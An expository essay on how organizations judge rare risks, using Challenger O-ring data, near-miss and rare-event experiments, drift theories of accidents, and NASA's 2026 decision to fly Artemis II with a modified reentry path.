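That graph leaves out the undamaged flights, which people had thought contained no information about temperature. It may not show exactly what the participants saw that night. *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger* (Simonoff, 1999) says that two Thiokol employees gave a similar table afterwards to illustrate the reasoning, and that the charts from that night were even less informative.

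Adding the undamaged flights changes the result by showing that damage was more common in the cold. The commission counted damage on all four flights with seals at 63°F or below, but on only 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above. The boosters from one of those 20 sank and could not be inspected, so the better count is 3 of 19. If temperature made no difference, there would be a 1 in 253 chance that the four coldest of the 23 inspected flights were all among the seven damaged ones. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data.

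Dalal and his colleagues used logistic regression, a method that fits a curve to data on yes-or-no outcomes and keeps every prediction between 0 and 100 percent. Simonoff's version for the 23 flights is:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 × t

Here t is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, p is the chance of damage to any one of the six primary rings in the field joints, and ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra degree lowers the odds of damage by about 11 percent. At 53°F, each ring has a 26 percent chance of damage, which means one or two damaged rings on a flight, and engineers had found two. At 31°F, the temperature forecast for the launch, the chance is 82 percent, according to *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data*, which would mean about five damaged rings out of six.

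The prediction for 31°F changes with the choice of data. It rose to 96 percent when Simonoff left out the unusual flight at 75°F, on which gas had blown past two rings without eroding them. The National Research Council counted only erosion and got 95 percent, but its 90 percent interval ran from 50 to 100 percent. In *The Challenger Space Shuttle Disaster*, Dixon estimated that the chance of damage to at least one seal was nearly 100 percent at 31°F and 94 percent at 53°F, the limit that Thiokol's engineers had recommended. Dixon calls this the probability of failure, but he used data on damage from flights that all returned safely.

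All these predictions go far beyond the data. The earlier flights launched at 53 to 81°F, and the forecast temperature was 22 degrees below the coldest of them. In *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008) call this an "enormous extrapolation". They argue that logistic regression is inherently unsuited to such a prediction, and propose a model that combines the flight data with experts' judgment about how the seals behave.

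Their criticism casts doubt on any precise figure for 31°F, but it does not support launching. NASA had no successful flights at that temperature, so its record could not show that the cold was safe. The data showed more damage as the temperature fell, and Thiokol's laboratory tests had shown that cold rubber was slow to regain its shape. Nobody had comparable evidence that the damage would stop increasing at lower temperatures.

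Erosion alone would not cause a disaster, so the National Research Council multiplied the chances of the successive steps: a 95 percent chance of erosion, a 29 percent chance that gas would blow past an eroded primary ring, and a 29 percent chance that the gas would then erode the secondary ring. This gave each joint about an 8 percent chance of secondary-ring erosion. An eroded secondary ring had never failed in flight, so the council could not estimate the chance of that final step from flight records. If that chance was 25 percent, the combined risk across the six joints was about 11 percent. The council gave a 90 percent interval of 1 to 12 percent for that case and presented the calculation only as an illustration.

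Dalal and his colleagues estimated at least a 13 percent chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, compared with at least 2 percent at 60°F. These estimates could not establish the exact risk, but they gave reason to wait for warmer weather, using evidence from flights that NASA had counted as successes.

The same data are less clear about the leak test, which engineers had suspected of damaging the rings by blowing holes in the putty. After allowing for temperature, the National Research Council found no statistically significant effect of test pressure on field-joint erosion. It called this result "curious". With so few damaged rings, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect.

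### The limits of failure-free testing

Engineers can sometimes run many more trials than NASA could afford, especially with software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated how much those trials would show. If a program has run for T hours without failing, and people know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another t hours is:

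T ÷ (T + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10 percent chance of lasting another 9,000. These estimates assume that conditions and the program's underlying failure rate stay the same.

Civil airliners must meet a much stricter requirement of less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Without other evidence, engineers would have to run a program without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance that it would last another billion.

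People who test software usually have other evidence too, such as the record of earlier programs built in the same way. But Littlewood and Strigini found that this evidence seldom makes up for what testing can't show. Someone who tests a program for 1,000 hours and concludes that it will probably run for a million hours without failing must have believed almost as much before the test. Littlewood and Strigini also applied Laplace's rule to development methods, and concluded that a method with a handful of successes and no failures could still easily fail on the next project.

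Rare faults can also go undetected during a long run of successes. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They give the US telephone network as an example of excellent reliability. Its switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

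Changing a program or moving it to a new setting weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Even a repair can introduce a new fault, and engineers have no general measure of how demanding a setting is for software, as they do for a booster seal with temperature and pressure. Software can also fail because of one unusual combination of events, with no earlier sign like a partly burned seal, so engineers may get less warning from it than NASA got from its boosters.

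Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. They said the main doubt was now whether the simulation was realistic and whether the software that judged the results could be trusted. They also denied having set a universal limit on what testing can prove, since a small shutdown system for a nuclear reactor is much easier to check than an air traffic control network.

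Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respected objected to using probabilities for design faults, arguing that the numbers waste effort and encourage self-deception. The managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 shows that self-deception is a real danger. But refusing to give a number does not remove the uncertainty, and people still have to decide whether to use the system. Littlewood and Strigini thought the people deciding should accept that their confidence is limited, openly set a less demanding requirement, or not use the system. The choice would then depend on how much risk society is willing to accept, and nobody would have to overstate what the tests had shown.

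## Why people and organizations move toward the edge

NASA's managers had deadlines and reputations at stake when they concluded from past flights that the next one would be safe. People in experiments make similar mistakes even with no launch schedule to meet. If a gamble rarely goes badly, most people who learn about it by trying it soon act as if it never will. Organizations add pressures such as cost and workload, which can move everyday work closer to failure without anyone deciding to take a risk.

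### Near misses

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and lower only after a failure. The participants were judging the result, even though it was partly luck.

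A second set of experiments tested whether near misses affect what people do next. In one, which Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen described in Harvard Business Review in 2011, participants decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover despite a 95 percent chance of a severe sandstorm. Such a storm had a 40 percent chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Half the participants also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. Three-quarters of that group chose to drive, compared with 13 percent of the others.

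This choice could be reasonable, since a rover that has survived several storms may be tougher than the 40 percent figure implies. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation, but found that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the chance of failure. Someone can therefore quote the official risk and still act as if it were smaller. Similarly, shuttle managers signed a waiver for the boosters that named the loss of the crew as a possible result, yet kept relying on the backup seal.

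Expertise gives limited protection. *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) describes experiments in which information about a near miss made people less likely to buy flood insurance, even if they had a special interest in risk and natural disasters. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) investigates the reason and finds that people who learned of a harmless near miss became more optimistic and took fewer precautions, but their general appetite for risk stayed the same.

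In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that seeing a near miss as a disaster that did not occur led people to make riskier choices, while seeing it as a disaster that almost happened encouraged precautions. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and it held among people with different levels of real experience.

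If a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, residents can conclude that the city is safe or that it was lucky. Dillon's *Close encounters* calls the first reading a "resilient" near miss and the second a "vulnerable" one. The burned O-rings also allowed both readings. Lawrence Mulloy emphasized that every damaged ring had sealed, while Roger Boisjoly saw blackened grease and thought the joint had almost failed.

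Most of these experiments used invented scenarios, in which a bad choice had little or no consequence for the participants. Evidence from real storms is less clear. Dillon cites a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead, but this false alarm had little influence on whether they left for Hurricane Fran later that year. The study is a reason to doubt that one harmless storm always makes people careless. It does not contradict the experiments, though, because these people had taken a precaution they turned out not to need, whereas NASA had skipped one and suffered no harm.

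### Learning about rare events from experience

Psychologists have found that people tend to give rare events too much weight when they read the odds, and too little when they learn from their own results.

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, by Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, describes an experiment by Greg Barron and Ido Erev (2003) in which participants chose repeatedly between two unmarked buttons. One always paid $3, and the other paid $4 on 80 percent of tries and nothing on the rest. Across the trials, 63 percent chose the risky button. When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky simply described the same two options to people in 1979, only 20 percent chose the risky one.

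Barron and Erev's participants had also made many choices instead of one, which might have explained the difference. Hertwig and colleagues removed this complication in a study of 100 students at the Technion in Israel. Half read the odds. The other half pressed two buttons as often as they liked, without winning or losing anything, and then made a single choice for real money. Each student faced three of six problems, so 25 students in each group answered each problem. The table gives the payoffs in points, worth two cents each.

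| Option with a rare event | Alternative | Chose it after reading the odds | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win 4, but a 20% chance of nothing | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |
| Lose 4, but a 20% chance of losing nothing | Lose 3 for certain | 72% | 44% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
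| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

Sampling made people more willing to risk the rare event in the first two problems, where it was bad, and less interested in it in the other four, where it was good. The difference in the fourth problem was too small to be statistically reliable. The second problem is the closest to a safety decision because people chose between a small certain loss and a small chance of a large one. The share who gambled in that problem doubled when people learned by sampling.

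One reason is that people stopped looking too soon. They typically pressed the buttons 15 times in total, or about seven times per button. Someone who presses a button seven times will miss a 1 in 10 event almost half the time. In the problem with the rare large loss, 12 of the 25 people saw the loss less often than its true odds implied. All 12 gambled, but only 6 of the other 13 did. People also gave more weight to what they saw later. The second half of their samples predicted 75 percent of their choices, compared with 59 percent for the first half.

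Critics questioned whether this is a flaw in human judgment. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar suggested in 2006 that people in such experiments had seen too few of the rare events, according to Barron and Ursino (2013) in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*. Barron and Ursino argue that the effect goes beyond this sampling error. The dispute matters in practice because, if sampling error were the whole explanation, telling people the true odds should solve the problem.

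Erev's *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* describes an experiment suggesting that a few uneventful results may outweigh odds that people already know. Participants read that they could lose 1 shekel for certain or take a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. The two options cost the same on average, so gambling was not a mistake in itself. Participants chose 25 times and, from the sixth trial, saw the results after each choice. Before they saw any results, they chose the gamble 49 percent of the time. After five trials with results, the figure was 65 percent, although the description had not changed.

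Erev explains this by assuming that people rely on a small number of past experiences even when they have many. Most samples of 13 or fewer experiences will not include a 1 in 20 event, and most samples of 68 or fewer will not include a 1 in 100 event.

In the data that Erev reviews, people were least likely to choose the best option against a rare event three trials after it happened, and most likely to choose it 11 to 16 trials after. Forgetting would not by itself produce this pattern. People who remember only the last few trials will usually remember no disasters, but they should be most cautious just after a loss, while they still remember it. Erev suggests that people compare their situation with similar moments in the past. Few earlier moments also came just after a rare loss, so people have very little evidence and easily conclude that another loss is unlikely.

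These experiments involve small sums and probabilities that are high by engineering standards. Engineers can also study why a part fails, which nobody can do with an unmarked button. We therefore cannot use the results to determine how much of NASA's confidence came from this habit. But they help explain how people could read an official warning and still act on what they had seen.

### When bad luck makes people too cautious

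Experience can also push people away from risk. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, argued that learners are biased against risky and unfamiliar options because one bad result can stop them from trying again. They called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

The bias arises because people avoid things they underrate and so learn nothing more about them, whereas they keep using things they overrate and eventually discover their mistake.

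*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which people use an option less after bad results but don't abandon it. Suppose the option's results vary but average zero. A person tries it twice, then ten more times if the average is positive but only once more if it is negative. If the first two tries average +1, ten more will bring the expected average down to about 0.17. If the first two average −1, one more will bring it up only to −0.67. Early bad luck therefore affects the person's estimate more than early good luck does. If individual results have a standard deviation of 1, the final estimate is 0.14 too low on average, and about 59 percent of people end up underrating the option.

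This happens even though the person calculates the average correctly. If people reasoned perfectly from what they knew beforehand and what they saw, their estimates would be right on average, but under Denrell's assumptions most of them would still underrate the option. Denrell also cites experiments that support the effect, research that uses it to explain why people trust others too little, and a field study of risk-taking by executives.

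The hot stove effect is compatible with the research on rare events. In Hertwig's experiment, people could look at more results without penalty, so a bad one did not end the search. In many real settings, it does. Suppose 100 factories adopt a shortcut that causes an accident once in 100 uses on average. After 24 uses each, about 79 of them will by luck have had no accident and will probably keep the shortcut, perhaps even where it is too dangerous. The other 21 will probably ban it, perhaps even where its benefits justify the risk.

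By Denrell's argument, people who overrate a dangerous practice will keep using it and may eventually learn the truth, but they may learn it from a fatal accident. They could learn it earlier from near misses if they experienced them as bad results. NASA counted burned seals as successes, so the burns never deterred it the way touching a hot stove would.

Denrell and March found that slower, less precise learning can counter excessive caution by making people more willing to try risky and new things, but it also makes them more likely to persist with bad ones.

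### Organizations under pressure

Individual habits of judgment do not explain why an organization with written rules, reviews and safety staff fails to correct those habits. There are four proposed explanations at the level of the organization. All describe drift, a gradual movement toward failure through small steps, but they differ on what moves and why.

The management scholars William Starbuck and Frances Milliken offered one of the earliest explanations in *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks* (1988). They argued that repeated success makes people confident and unused safety margins look wasteful. Managers looking for savings therefore trim a test, remove some material or increase a load. Each change has a plausible reason and usually works, which encourages the next one. In effect, managers keep experimenting with smaller margins until something breaks.

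In fine-tuning, a team can weaken a part that has always worked perfectly because it seems stronger than necessary. Normalization of deviance starts with an anomaly, and people then change their idea of what is acceptable. NASA did both with the shuttle's boosters. It fine-tuned them by thinning their steel walls and increasing their thrust so that the shuttle could carry heavier loads, and it normalized deviance by accepting burned O-rings.

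Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, placed less emphasis on confidence and more on everyday pressures. *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) places everyday work inside three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organization goes bankrupt, beyond the second, people have more work than they will put up with, and beyond the third, there are accidents. Managers push work away from bankruptcy, and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs. People try many small variations in how they work, and because these pressures favour the cheaper and easier ones, work moves toward the accident boundary.

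People cannot easily see this boundary because well-designed systems have several layers of protection. If someone skips one check, the others usually prevent any harm, so the shortcut appears safe. Whether a shortcut is safe also depends on what people elsewhere are doing. Rasmussen used the example of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which left Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew member responsible for the doors was asleep, the captain had no indicator light for them, and the bow was low in the water because the crew had added ballast so that vehicles could use the ramp. Crews were also under pressure to leave quickly. Different people were responsible for these conditions, and none could see how the conditions would combine.

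In Rasmussen's model, pressure to reduce cost and effort can cause drift without anyone noticing a warning, discussing it and deciding that it is acceptable. Vaughan also thought schedule and cost mattered, but she wanted to know how they affected people's interpretation of damage they had already seen.

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook defined practical drift as the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. He developed the idea from an accident on April 14, 1994, in which two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board.

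Planners write rules for situations in which several units must work closely together. On most days the units hardly affect one another, so each adapts the rules to its own work. In Iraq, no aircraft was supposed to enter the zone until fighters had checked it, but Army helicopters regularly went in earlier. They also used a different radio frequency from the fighters and the wrong identification code for that area. None of this caused a disaster until the fighter pilots met two helicopters and had to identify them quickly. Each unit had adapted its own procedures but assumed the others still followed the original ones.

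Practical drift can occur without any review. Nobody has to know about the whole departure, because it is spread across units that each see only their own part. At NASA, by contrast, the same people reviewed the O-ring damage and accepted it, in official meetings and with written reasons.

In the broadest of the four accounts, *Drift into Failure* (2011), the safety researcher and pilot Sidney Dekker argued that scarce resources, competition and small steps can lead a complex organization to disaster even though every part of it seems to work normally. Regulators and safety departments may take part by approving each step. One of his cases is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in 2000 and killed 88 people after a worn screw mechanism in the tail failed. The manufacturer had originally recommended greasing the mechanism every 300 to 350 flight hours. By 1996, after a series of extensions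 that each looked modest compared with the one before, the airline was greasing it every eight months, or about every 2,550 hours.

The airline's greasing schedule is a clear example of a moving baseline, but not necessarily of normalization of deviance, because people can extend an official interval without ever seeing the new one as a deviation. Dekker's drift can include normalization of deviance as one of its mechanisms, along with fine-tuning and the pressures Rasmussen described. Drift explains more accidents than Vaughan's idea but is harder to test.

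### Can these models be wrong?

Hindsight is a problem for these models too, because an investigator can find small steps before almost any accident. The investigator can say that an organization drifted if it fails, and that it corrected itself or may still be drifting if it survives. A theory that fits all these outcomes explains very little. In Rasmussen's model, the boundary is also invisible, so nobody can measure how far an organization is from it.

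To make this explanation testable, researchers would have to predict what should change. For example, workers should depart further from written procedures the longer they go without an accident, and should do so faster where managers cut costs harder. Researchers could check both predictions in workplaces that never have a disaster.

Airlines already record some of the necessary data. Their rules tell pilots to abandon a landing if the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise unstable near the ground. In a 2017 report, the Flight Safety Foundation found that pilots did so in only about 3 percent of unstable approaches. Almost all of the flights that continued landed safely. This is strong evidence that a large gap between rules and practice can exist without an accident. It does not show that the gap grew over time, and some of the limits may be too strict.

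Starbuck and Milliken's model predicts that success can make later failure more likely if people respond to it by cutting margins. *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Madsen and Vinit Desai's study of successful and failed space launches, examined a related question. It found that organizations learned more from failures than from successes and retained the lessons of failure longer. This supports the idea that people learn less from success than they think. But learning little from success is different from being harmed by it, so the study does not establish that cutting margins after successes caused later failures.

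The history of air travel suggests that drift is not inevitable. American airlines have competed fiercely on price since Congress deregulated them in 1978, yet flying has become much safer. Rasmussen could reply that training, better aircraft and regulation more than offset the pressure to cut costs. That is probably right, but it means that cost pressure alone is a poor predictor of whether an organization will become less safe.

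The models are also poor at identifying which organization will fail next, since nearly every company has limited money and tired staff. Even with a perfect measure of drift, predictions would often name the wrong organization, because accidents depend partly on chance. All 100 factories in the earlier example took the same risk, and only 21 had an accident. Unsafe shortcuts and near misses would be a fairer test of the models because they are more common than disasters.

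Some organizations drift and then recover. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler found that pharmaceutical companies paid more attention to safety after a serious error, then gradually shifted back toward innovation. This looks more like a repeated swing than a steady slide toward disaster. It also suggests that a recovery may not last and may begin only after serious harm.

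Near misses could start a recovery sooner. ScienceBlog reports on a study, coauthored by Madsen, of anomalies recorded on NASA's uncrewed missions between 1989 and 2010. People recognized more near misses when leaders emphasized safety over goals such as efficiency and when they stressed the project's importance. The researchers followed ordinary missions over two decades instead of working backwards from one accident, which avoids much of the hindsight bias. But they measured whether people recognized near misses, and an organization can recognize and carefully document one and still decide to fly.

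## When it is right to relax a margin

It is sometimes right to relax a safety limit, because the limit was too strict. In 1953 American regulators barred two-engine airliners from routes more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport, since the piston engines of the time failed fairly often. Jet engines proved much more reliable, and the FAA allowed 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988.

Regulators loosened this safety rule in steps after a run of successes, which looks like a moving baseline from outside, but the FAA set the engine reliability required for each step in advance. For flights up to 120 minutes from an airport, it wanted a type of engine to shut down in flight no more than about once in 20,000 hours, and for 180 minutes, no more than once in 50,000. Airlines flew enough hours to measure rates that low.

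NASA also cited past successes when it accepted burned O-rings and missing foam. Comparing those decisions with the FAA's suggests five conditions that people can check before the next attempt, while nobody knows how it will end:

- They understand the physical cause of the surprise.
- They wrote down a limit before they knew the result.
- The next case lies within conditions they have tested.
- Someone independent of the project can refuse.
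- Those who want to proceed have to make the case.

None of these works as a simple checklist, because each gives the wrong answer in some real cases.

### Where the conditions go wrong

Before relaxing a margin, people should ask whether they understand the cause of the damage well enough to predict the next result. Knowing the cause gives engineers some chance of predicting how bad the damage could get, but it is not always enough. After the second shuttle flight, Marshall's engineers blamed a hole in the putty for the burned O-ring, and later tests supported them, but they still could not predict the depth of the next burn. A large enough record of results can make up for not fully understanding the cause, though hardly any spacecraft will have one. Doctors still do not fully know how general anaesthetics produce unconsciousness, but they have given them to so many millions of patients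 that they can estimate the risks from results alone.

A limit written in advance stops people from choosing one that fits the latest result. Thiokol had such a limit for O-ring erosion in 1984. When a nozzle ring eroded by nearly twice the limit the next year, Lawrence Mulloy argued that the limit did not apply to a ring that had never sealed. Nobody had written down what would happen if the damage exceeded the limit. Refusing ever to revise a limit is also a mistake, and would have kept jets under a rule made for piston engines. Organizations that revise their own limits, as AI companies do with their safety policies, need to give reasons that would have justified the change before the limit became inconvenient.

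Even an independent reviewer can drift along with an applicant when it sees one modest request at a time, with data the applicant has chosen. Before the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261, the FAA could have refused to let the airline grease the tail mechanism less often. It approved the longer interval, and crash investigators later named that approval as a contributing cause.

Placing the burden of proof on those who want to proceed works badly when waiting is also dangerous. In the 1980s, people with AIDS were dying while the US Food and Drug Administration waited for full evidence that new drugs worked. Activists protested outside its headquarters in 1988, and in 1992 the agency created a faster route that let it approve a drug on early signs of benefit if the company went on to confirm them. The burden of proof is much easier to justify for a shuttle launch, because a delay costs money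 but seldom leads to deaths.

The remaining condition, that the next case should lie within tested conditions, can be hard to judge. The heat shield of NASA's Orion capsule passed tests in conditions harsher than those of its flight, but pieces of it still broke off during the flight.

### How Orion's shield lost material

Orion is the capsule that carries astronauts in Artemis, NASA's program to return people to the Moon. It first flew around the Moon without a crew in 2022, on the Artemis I mission. Its heat shield is made of Avcoat, an epoxy resin with silica fibres and tiny glass spheres. When Avcoat heats up, the resin breaks down into a charred outer layer and gases that carry heat away as they escape through the char. The char is supposed to wear away gradually, but on Artemis I it cracked and came off in chunks at more than 100 places.

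The capsule still landed on target, and officials said astronauts on board would have had no problems, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry*. The safe return of flights with burned O-rings had similarly reassured shuttle managers.

Inspectors also found damage at the bolts that had joined the capsule to its service module. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) describes how unexpected melting and erosion there opened a gap that let more heat into the bolts. For Artemis II, the first flight with a crew, NASA changed the bolts slightly and packed more insulation into the gaps. The shield was a harder problem, and in May 2024 engineers were still considering a new design and a different path through the atmosphere.

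NASA announced that December that the Avcoat was not porous enough, so gas had built up inside until it cracked the char. Workers had injected Avcoat by hand into the cells of a honeycomb for the Apollo capsules and an Orion test flight in 2014. NASA switched to 186 moulded blocks for Artemis I. *Artemisa II* (Marín, 2026) describes the blocks as easier to make and inspect but apparently less permeable.

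The capsule's route home made the buildup of trapped gas worse. Artemis I used a "skip" entry, in which the capsule dips into the atmosphere, rises again and then descends for good. Between the two dips the heating eased, so char formed more slowly while the resin underneath was still hot enough to give off gas. NASA's earlier ground tests missed the problem because they used much stronger heating, which had seemed cautious but quickly produced porous char that let the gas out. Amit Kshatriya, a senior official in the Moon program, spoke of "a lot of little links in the error chain", as quoted in The Space Review's *Artemis reentry* (2024).

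There was good evidence for this explanation. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* reports that some parts of the Artemis I shield happened to be more permeable and did not lose char in the same way. Both kinds of Avcoat were on the same flight, so the speed, route and design were the same for each. Engineers also reproduced the cracking in an arc jet, a test chamber that blasts samples with extremely hot gas.

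### The decision to fly a crew

NASA decided to keep the heat shield and change the reentry path. In the new "lofted" entry, the capsule would rise less between its two periods of heating. According to Marín, it would shed the same total energy but spend about 13 minutes at high temperatures instead of 20, so gas would have less time to build up.

An outside team chaired by Paul Hill, a former shuttle flight director, had reviewed the investigation. The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* reports that Hill went into his first meeting with the engineers in April 2024 with little doubt that Artemis II had a big problem. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut on the team, said in a CNN report carried by AccuWeather that the spacecraft had "a deviant heat shield", but he also thought NASA understood the problem. He supported the flight while still regarding the shield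 as defective.

Jared Isaacman, NASA's new administrator, held a further review in January 2026 and then expressed confidence in Orion's heat shield. AeroSpace News' *NASA Administrator Isaacman Clears Orion Heat Shield for Artemis II Launch* (2026) mentions a "damage tolerance evaluation", in which engineers studied whether the capsule could survive worse damage than they expected. Such a study is valuable because it does not depend on an accurate damage forecast.

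Charles Camarda was the best-known opponent. He had been a NASA research scientist for two decades, flown on the first shuttle mission after the Columbia accident and later directed engineering at NASA's center in Houston. He said he had spent months trying to get NASA's leaders to listen. He thought the agency could have solved the problem long before, but its leaders "keep kicking the can down the road". He saw the same kind of reasoning that had preceded both shuttle accidents. Zimmerman's *Former astronaut once again blasts NASA decision to fly Artemis-2 manned* reported that he was still worried after the January review. The Space Review's *Normalization of deviance* also applied Vaughan's term to Artemis.

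Critics doubted that NASA could predict how the heat shield would perform. NASA had cracked small samples of Avcoat, the shield's material, after the Artemis I flight showed what to look for. But it could not test a full-size shield on the ground in the conditions of the new entry, and critics pointed out that its models had failed to predict the Artemis I damage. NASA had not changed the material or flown the new route without a crew. Pope, a critic interviewed by Scientific American, put the chance of a heat shield failure between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50, although he expected the mission to end successfully.

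Another uncrewed flight would have resolved most of this. But NASA's inspector general had estimated that each early Artemis launch would cost $4.1 billion, and the test would have delayed the program again.

Of the five conditions, NASA's case was strongest on the cause. Its physical explanation of the damage accounted for where the damage had occurred, and NASA used that explanation to choose the remedy. NASA also accepted the burden of proof more fully than it had with the shuttle's foam. It postponed Artemis II repeatedly and flew it more than three years after Artemis I, whereas it had launched another shuttle within two months of the foam loss on STS-112.

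The record on the other three conditions is mixed. NASA warned before the re-entry that some char would probably come off, but that forecast was so vague that few results could contradict it. Hill's team was independent and knowledgeable, but it could only advise. Camarda and Pope were right that nobody had tested a full-size shield on the new route, so the first such test would have astronauts aboard.

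Mission managers voted unanimously to launch Artemis II, officials told CNN (via KEYT). The mission left Florida with four astronauts on April 1, 2026. Its flight director described the end of the trip as "13 minutes of things that have to go right" (Fortune, 2026).

### What the inspection found

The capsule splashed down in the Pacific on April 10. Reid Wiseman, the commander, looked at the shield with his crew and saw a little char loss at the shoulder, where the shield meets the capsule's sloping sides. In its first assessment, NASA (2026) found much less char loss than on Artemis I, in line with the arc-jet tests. After six months of further analysis, NASA (2026) confirmed that the shield had "performed as expected".

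| | Artemis I, 2022 | Artemis II, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | None | Four |
| Shield | Avcoat blocks | Same design |
| Separation bolts | Original design | Slightly changed, with more insulation |
| Time at high temperatures | About 20 minutes | About 13 minutes |
| Places that lost char | 103 | 9 |
| Unexpected wear around the bolts | Yes | None |

NASA estimates that cracking and material loss fell about tenfold. EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026) reports that testing is continuing.

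### What one good outcome proves

The safe landing by itself is only weak evidence that the risk was low. Suppose someone thought before the flight that the risk of failure was equally likely to be 1 in 5 or 1 in 1,000. A successful flight had an 80 percent chance under the first figure and a 99.9 percent chance under the second, so afterwards that person should raise the probability of the lower risk from 50 percent to about 56. If the choice had been between 1 in 50 and 1 in 1,000, the probability would rise only to about 50.5 percent. Pope had expected the mission to succeed, so its success could not show that he was wrong.

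The shield itself is much better evidence. If the new route had made no difference, a shield of the same design should have lost char in roughly 100 places. It lost char in nine, a drop that would be almost impossible by chance. Engineers expected a large drop based on NASA's explanation, so the result makes that explanation more credible and a risk as high as 1 in 5 on this route much harder to believe. Shuttle managers neglected this kind of measurement when they counted burned seals as successes.

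Some uncertainty remains because the comparison involves only two shields, which could have differed in ways nobody has measured. The number of damaged places also does not show how close the worst one came to letting heat through. The result would not apply to a capsule that came back faster or by another route, because the Avcoat was sensitive to speed and route.

Whether NASA was right to launch depends on what its managers knew on April 1. The experiments on near misses show how easily people give a manager credit for luck. Given what NASA's managers knew, the decision was defensible and was not normalization of deviance, because NASA treated harmless damage as a failure, found a cause and changed the flight. But managers accepted a risk they could have reduced with an uncrewed test, and the good result does not show that the test was unnecessary.

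NASA could still misuse the result by treating nine damaged places as normal and judging the next shield against them. The Space.com article *Artemis 2's heat shield seems to have aced its trial by fire* reports that Artemis II was the last flight of this shield design, so NASA has less opportunity to make this mistake than shuttle managers had.

Judging by results can also make a reasonable precaution look excessive, as the case of Boeing's Starliner capsule shows. In June 2024 several of its thrusters failed as it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station, though it still docked. After months of debate, NASA sent Starliner home empty and kept the astronauts on the station until another company's capsule could collect them. Starliner landed safely, so the astronauts would probably have survived the trip. That does not show that NASA was too cautious, because nobody had been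 able to establish beforehand that the thrusters would work.

### The technical authority after Columbia

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted people outside the shuttle program to control its safety requirements. It proposed an independent technical authority that would approve every waiver and decide what counted as an anomaly. The authority would get its money directly from NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Program managers could not then have classified foam loss as an "action" rather than an anomaly, as they did after STS-112.

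NASA set up a version of this in 2005 under its chief engineer. A year later it moved much of the authority to senior engineers at its centers, who report to their center's director rather than to the managers of the projects they check. Safety and medical staff have similar powers. Someone who disagrees with a decision can file a formal dissent and appeal as far as the administrator.

The system had an early test in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after Columbia. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, voted against launching because foam might still come off around some brackets on the tank. O'Connor had also questioned the case for flying despite foam loss before STS-113, but that flight went ahead once managers corrected a label. This time the objection went on record as a "no". The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled it, arguing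 that the crew could wait on the space station for rescue if foam damaged the shuttle. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, and the flight ended safely.

Their vote did not stop the launch, so the authority was weaker than the Board had intended. But the vote made the person in charge hear the objection and answer it openly, which had not happened the night before Challenger's launch. Griffin's answer also relied on a real safeguard, since astronauts could now inspect the heat shield in orbit.

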